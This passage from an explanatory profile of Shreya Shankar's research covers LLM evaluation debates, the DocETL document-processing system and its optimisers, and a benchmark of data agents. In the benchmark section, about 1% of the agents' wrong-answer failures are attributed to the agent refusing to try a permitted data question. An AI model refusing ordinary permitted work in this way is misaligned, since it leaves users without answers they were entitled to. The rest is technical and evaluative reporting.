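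Her case partly depends on LLMs missing errors, which they may do less often as they improve. A demonstration from 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The argument from criteria drift holds up better. Even a model that never missed an error would need its user to define what counts as one, and users often don't know until they have seen some outputs.

Other people doubt that teams need so much formal evaluation. *The Return of the Eval*, a blog post, describes a backlash among developers who had spent weeks labelling examples by hand, only for a better model to make the failures disappear. *We Iterate on Models We Can Iterate on Evals Too* recommends starting with perhaps five examples and a rough evaluator, which developers gradually bring closer to human judgment. If criteria drift, human judgment will change too, but a rough evaluator at least takes less work to replace.

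A stronger objection is that developers can make good products by using them constantly and trusting their own sense of what works, which people in the field call "vibes". When Shankar and Husain discussed this in a September 2025 podcast episode from Lenny's Newsletter, Shankar replied that people define evals too rigidly. In her view, evals always involve some error analysis, but how a team turns it into measurements depends on the product's stage. She said the aim was to improve the product, not to do evals perfectly.

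On that definition, a developer who uses the product every day and keeps track of what goes wrong is already doing a kind of eval. This makes the disagreement smaller, but partly by widening the meaning of "eval". The definition also doesn't settle when developers can stand in for their users. Programmers building a coding tool can often tell for themselves whether its output is good. The developers of a lesson planner would learn less from using it themselves, because they are less likely to know what a teacher would reject.

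## DocETL, data agents and the move to Carnegie Mellon

### Police records

SPADE and EvalGen help developers check an LLM's outputs one at a time. DocETL, which Shankar and her colleagues released as open-source software in October 2024, is for people who want to ask the same question of thousands of documents. According to AI Engineer, she built it after journalists at Berkeley needed to analyse large collections of public records. Most of these records are unstructured data, such as reports, transcripts and letters, which nobody has arranged in tables. A conventional database can store them but can't list the officers accused of misconduct in them.

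Shankar's collaborators at the Police Records Access Project had a collection of this kind. The project requests records from nearly 700 California agencies every year, and its database holds millions of documents, according to *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025) by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which helped build the database. The files arrived with little indication of which ones belonged together, so the team used LLMs to extract key facts and group the files into cases, with people supervising throughout.

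If a journalist asks an LLM to list every allegation of misconduct in a case file, the file may be too long for the LLM to take in at once. Even when the file fits, the LLM may miss some allegations, and the journalist would have to read the whole file to notice.

### How DocETL rewrites a plan

A DocETL user writes a pipeline as a list of operations. Most consist of an instruction in ordinary English and a list of the fields the answer should contain. The main ones are:

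- **Map:** apply an instruction to each document, such as "list the officers accused of misconduct".
- **Filter:** keep only the documents that meet a condition.
- **Resolve:** find different versions of the same name and replace them with one.
- **Reduce:** combine a group of documents into one result, such as a summary for each officer.

Suppose a case file is 150,000 tokens (words and word fragments) long. GPT-4o-mini, the LLM used in most of the team's tests, can take only 128,000. The user writes a map that lists each officer and allegation, then a reduce that summarises the allegations against each officer. The team's basic version, which did not rewrite these steps, cut text from the middle of the file until it fit, so it would lose any allegation made there.

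DocETL can replace the single map with a longer sequence:

Map ⇒ Split → Gather → Map → Reduce

For the police records, it settled on a plan that would handle this file as follows:

1. An LLM extracts details that apply to the whole file.
2. Split cuts the file into 12 chunks of up to 12,840 tokens.
3. Gather adds context to each chunk: the two previous chunks in full, a summary of anything earlier, and the headings above it. If a chunk only says "he", the LLM can then work out which officer it means.
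4. The map runs on each chunk.
5. Another LLM call checks the resulting list. If it finds that an officer is missing, the first LLM gets this feedback and tries again.
6. DocETL merges the 12 lists, matches different versions of each officer's name and writes the summaries.

Database engineers use the term query rewriting for replacing a data-processing plan with another intended to do the same job more accurately or cheaply. A conventional database makes only changes that are certain to give the same answer, so the choice of plan affects only speed. DocETL cannot guarantee the same answer. Its original 13 rewriting patterns, which the team calls directives, specify only the outline of a change, such as splitting a document or dividing a complicated instruction into simpler ones. An LLM agent writes the new instructions, and a badly written one can make the results worse.

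DocETL therefore tests rewrites on a sample of the documents. For each operation, an LLM writes a task-specific prompt and uses it to check the outputs for problems. If it finds any, another LLM drafts alternatives from the directives that apply. DocETL runs the alternatives, has an LLM rate their outputs, and compares the six best in pairs. The alternative that wins the most comparisons goes into the plan.

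DocETL therefore depends on an LLM judge, the kind of evaluator that EvalGen's users had found hard to trust. The team tested the judge on 30 rewritten plans for extracting clauses from contracts. Six plans left out the placeholder for the contract's text, so the LLM received instructions but no contract. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the plans' true accuracy, which corresponds to putting about 82% of pairs in the right order. That is useful for choosing among many plans but doesn't guarantee finding the best one.

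### How much more accurate it was

The team reported that DocETL's plans were 25% to 80% more accurate than carefully built alternatives. These are relative gains on different measures, and some started from low scores.

The contract test involved finding 41 types of clause in 50 legal contracts that experts had already labelled. A single map found 43% of the clauses. DocETL replaced it with 21 maps that each looked for one to three related types, and these found 72%. DocETL's plan had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for LOTUS, the best competing system. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of clauses found with the share of extractions that are correct. Only 40% of DocETL's extractions were correct, the same as for LOTUS, so its higher F1 came from finding more of the clauses. Running the plan cost $1.46, compared with 8 cents for the single map.

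Another test used ten documents, each containing 300 customer reviews of a video game. The LLM had to pick ten positive and ten negative reviews and put them in date order. With the basic plan, 47% of the review numbers it returned did not exist in the source. DocETL reduced this to 31% and improved the ordering, but accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews stayed about the same. For 733 case files on reported paranormal events, DocETL added a resolve operation to merge labels such as "UFO Sighting" and "Event Type: UFO Sighting". It also processed the files in batches, which raised the number of distinct locations it found from 298 to 435.

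The 80% figure comes from a test that required DocETL to link 250 biomedical papers to the drug reactions they discussed, out of about 24,000 possibilities. It compares DocETL with the team's reconstruction of a LOTUS pipeline, on a measure that covers the top 25 suggestions. On the top five, DocETL scored 0.281 and the reconstruction 0.213, but LOTUS's developers had reported 0.241 for their own version.

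The labels in this test were also unreliable. In *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing*, Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check the apparent mistakes of a later DocETL pipeline on 50 of the papers. Only 8 of the pipeline's 192 supposedly false suggestions were real errors, and correcting the labels raised the pipeline's score from 38% to 97.5%. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-5's judgments by hand and agreed with all of them. Small differences between systems on the original labels therefore mean little.

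The 227 documents from the police project had no set of correct answers, so GPT-4o-mini graded the summaries on three yes-or-no criteria. One of the researchers checked a sample of the grades for each criterion and agreed with at least 92% of them. DocETL's plan raised the share of summaries with a date and location from 67% to 92%, and the share that described every identified incident in detail from 42% to 80%. A plan that DocETL rejected did almost as well on detail, but only 10% of its summaries included a date and location.

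None of the three criteria measured whether the summaries missed an allegation or blamed the wrong officer, the mistakes that would matter most to a journalist and to the officer. Finding the plan cost about $100 and running it on the sample cost $1.35, but the project had already spent more than $50,000 processing its documents.

### Public defenders and other users

DocETL had about 1,700 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2025 and 3,700 in March 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. The team has named some users, including the Scottish Climate Intelligence Service, which looks for sustainability initiatives that organisations and regional authorities have in common.

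Shankar says that public defenders in California have used DocETL to analyse court documents for two criminal trials. Under the California Racial Justice Act, defendants can challenge a charge, conviction or sentence on grounds of racial bias. *Using New Generative AI Data-Processing Tool, DocETL* (Im and Shankar, 2025) explains how lawyers and researchers can search large batches of court documents for racially coded language.

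Wei and colleagues describe a related project with the public defender's office in a major California city. Sentence enhancements are circumstances, such as threatening someone with a firearm, that lengthen a sentence, and the lawyers want to know whether courts apply them equally across racial groups. The plan is to extract evidence of eight types from tens of thousands of pages of police reports and trial transcripts, then compare it with what the courts charged. The office's guidelines require at least 95% of the extracted evidence to be correct. DocETL's 40% in the contract test is far below that, though the tasks differ and the contract test used a small, cheap model.

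### Helping users refine their pipelines

Criteria drift suggests that users often don't know what they want until they have seen some results, but DocETL's first optimiser relied on them knowing from the start. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) added an interface to help users work out what they want. Users attach notes to documents and outputs as they read, and an LLM turns the notes into suggested changes to the prompt. Another LLM runs in the background and recommends splitting an operation that looks too complicated.

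The team watched ten people use DocWrangler and recorded more than 1,500 sessions on a public version. Some users began with a vague prompt to find out what the documents contained. Others turned open-ended questions into choices between fixed categories, because the answers were easier to check.

Shankar also worked on *RAG Without the Lag*, led by Quentin Romero Lauro, an undergraduate she mentored. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the LLM's prompt. A wrong answer may come from the search or from the LLM, and the project gave developers an interactive way to debug RAG pipelines. According to AI Engineer, it won a Best Paper award at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction.

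### Lower costs

Running a strong LLM on every document is expensive. A common way to save money is a model cascade, which runs a cheap model first and uses the expensive one only on documents where the cheap model's confidence is low. This saves little if the question is too hard for the cheap model.

Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing*, also vary the question and the amount of text given to the model. Suppose an analyst wants to know which Supreme Court opinions overturn a lower court's decision. The cheap model can first check an excerpt for any mention of a lower court. If it finds none with high confidence, the document needs no further work. Otherwise, the cascade tries other simple questions or longer excerpts before sending the full opinion to the expensive model.

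Across eight tasks, task cascades cost 36% less on average than model cascades, with a target for both of 90% accuracy, measured as agreement with the expensive model. If that model is correct on 80% of documents, a cascade that agrees with it on 90% could be correct on as few as 70%.

Wei and colleagues' newer optimiser, MOAR, searches for plans that are both cheap and accurate. It adds 18 directives, including some that replace an LLM operation with ordinary code. It evaluates whole pipelines because the best version of one step can depend on the next. For example, a map that extracts short quotations may be more accurate by itself, but longer quotations may help a later reduce discard false matches.

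MOAR starts from the user's pipeline and builds a tree of rewritten versions. It measures each version's contribution as its accuracy minus the best accuracy of any other version that costs the same or less. To decide which version to rewrite next, it calculates a score:

score = average contribution of the version and its descendants + √(2 ln N ÷ n)

Here n counts the version and its descendants, and N is the same count for its parent. The square root is larger for versions that MOAR has explored less, which keeps it from searching only around an early success. In the tests, MOAR tried 40 pipelines per task and measured accuracy on documents with known answers.

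On average, MOAR's best plans were 27% more accurate than those of ABACUS, the next-best optimiser, and MOAR could match ABACUS's best accuracy at 55% of the cost. ABACUS could run only four of the six tasks. MOAR matched its best accuracy for less than 30% of the cost on three of these, but needed 84% more on the fourth, the drug-reaction task. On a task about errors in medical notes, an LLM agent with the same directives but without MOAR's search did slightly better than MOAR.

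### The Data Agent Benchmark

DocETL's users choose the operations, and an LLM then rewrites them. A data agent, by contrast, is an LLM that answers questions about data by choosing and running its own queries and code. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ruiying Ma, Shankar and nine co-authors tested how well these agents handle the kind of data companies have. Ma and Shankar share first authorship, and the others come from Berkeley, the University of Washington and PromptQL.

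The team first interviewed six organisations that were building data agents. Their data was spread across several databases, the same customer or product could have a different identifier in each, and some answers had to be extracted from free text. Some questions required specialist knowledge, such as how to adjust share prices after a stock split.

Company data is private, so the team recreated these problems in public data. For a set of book reviews, it put the books and reviews in separate databases and gave the book identifiers different names in each. It also removed the column of publication dates and had an LLM work each date into a sentence. The finished Data Agent Benchmark has 104 questions across 17 datasets and four database systems.

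Each agent had five attempts at every question. GPT-5.5 gave the right answer in 57% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%, with each dataset weighted equally. Even with five attempts, the best agent solved only 70% of the questions. Telling the agents how the team had altered the data made little difference, and sometimes led them to distrust a correct answer. The scoring was lenient in that a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer, even alongside wrong information. The models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do considerably better.

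To find out what went wrong, two researchers read 30 failed attempts and defined types of failure. GPT-5 then classified 196 attempts. Among those that finished with a wrong answer, it attributed:

- 57% to faulty execution, such as a search for a publication year that picked up part of a book's ISBN
- 31% to a wrong plan, such as averaging each book's average rating when the question was about individual reviews
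- 11% to looking in the wrong place
- 1% to refusing to try

A researcher checked 30 of GPT-5's classifications and fully agreed with 20. When GPT-5.4 repeated the classification, it put faulty execution at 44% and wrong plans at 42%. There is therefore good evidence that agents usually find the right data and then mishandle it, but weaker evidence on whether planning or execution is the bigger problem.

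Many failures involved free text. The agents nearly always extracted information with regular expressions, which search for patterns of characters. A pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so an agent recorded the wrong sex for some cancer patients. No agent answered any of the patent questions, where dates took forms such as "March the 18th, 2019" that their patterns didn't cover. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ever used an LLM to read the text, and only on one dataset. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made extraction tools, including ones that use an LLM, as DocETL's map operation already does.

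### Carnegie Mellon

In 2025, Shankar took part in Rising Stars, a workshop for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science who are considering academic jobs. Her workshop profile lists her as a member of Berkeley's Data Systems and Foundations group, with publications at conferences on databases, user interfaces and language processing. She applied for faculty positions near the end of her doctorate.

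Shankar, who has a visiting post at Carnegie Mellon, is due to join its computer science faculty as a tenure-track assistant professor in 2027, according to AI Engineer. PromptLayer, a company that makes tools for managing prompts, gives the same year and cites Shankar's website. She will also have a courtesy (secondary) appointment in the university's Human-Computer Interaction Institute.
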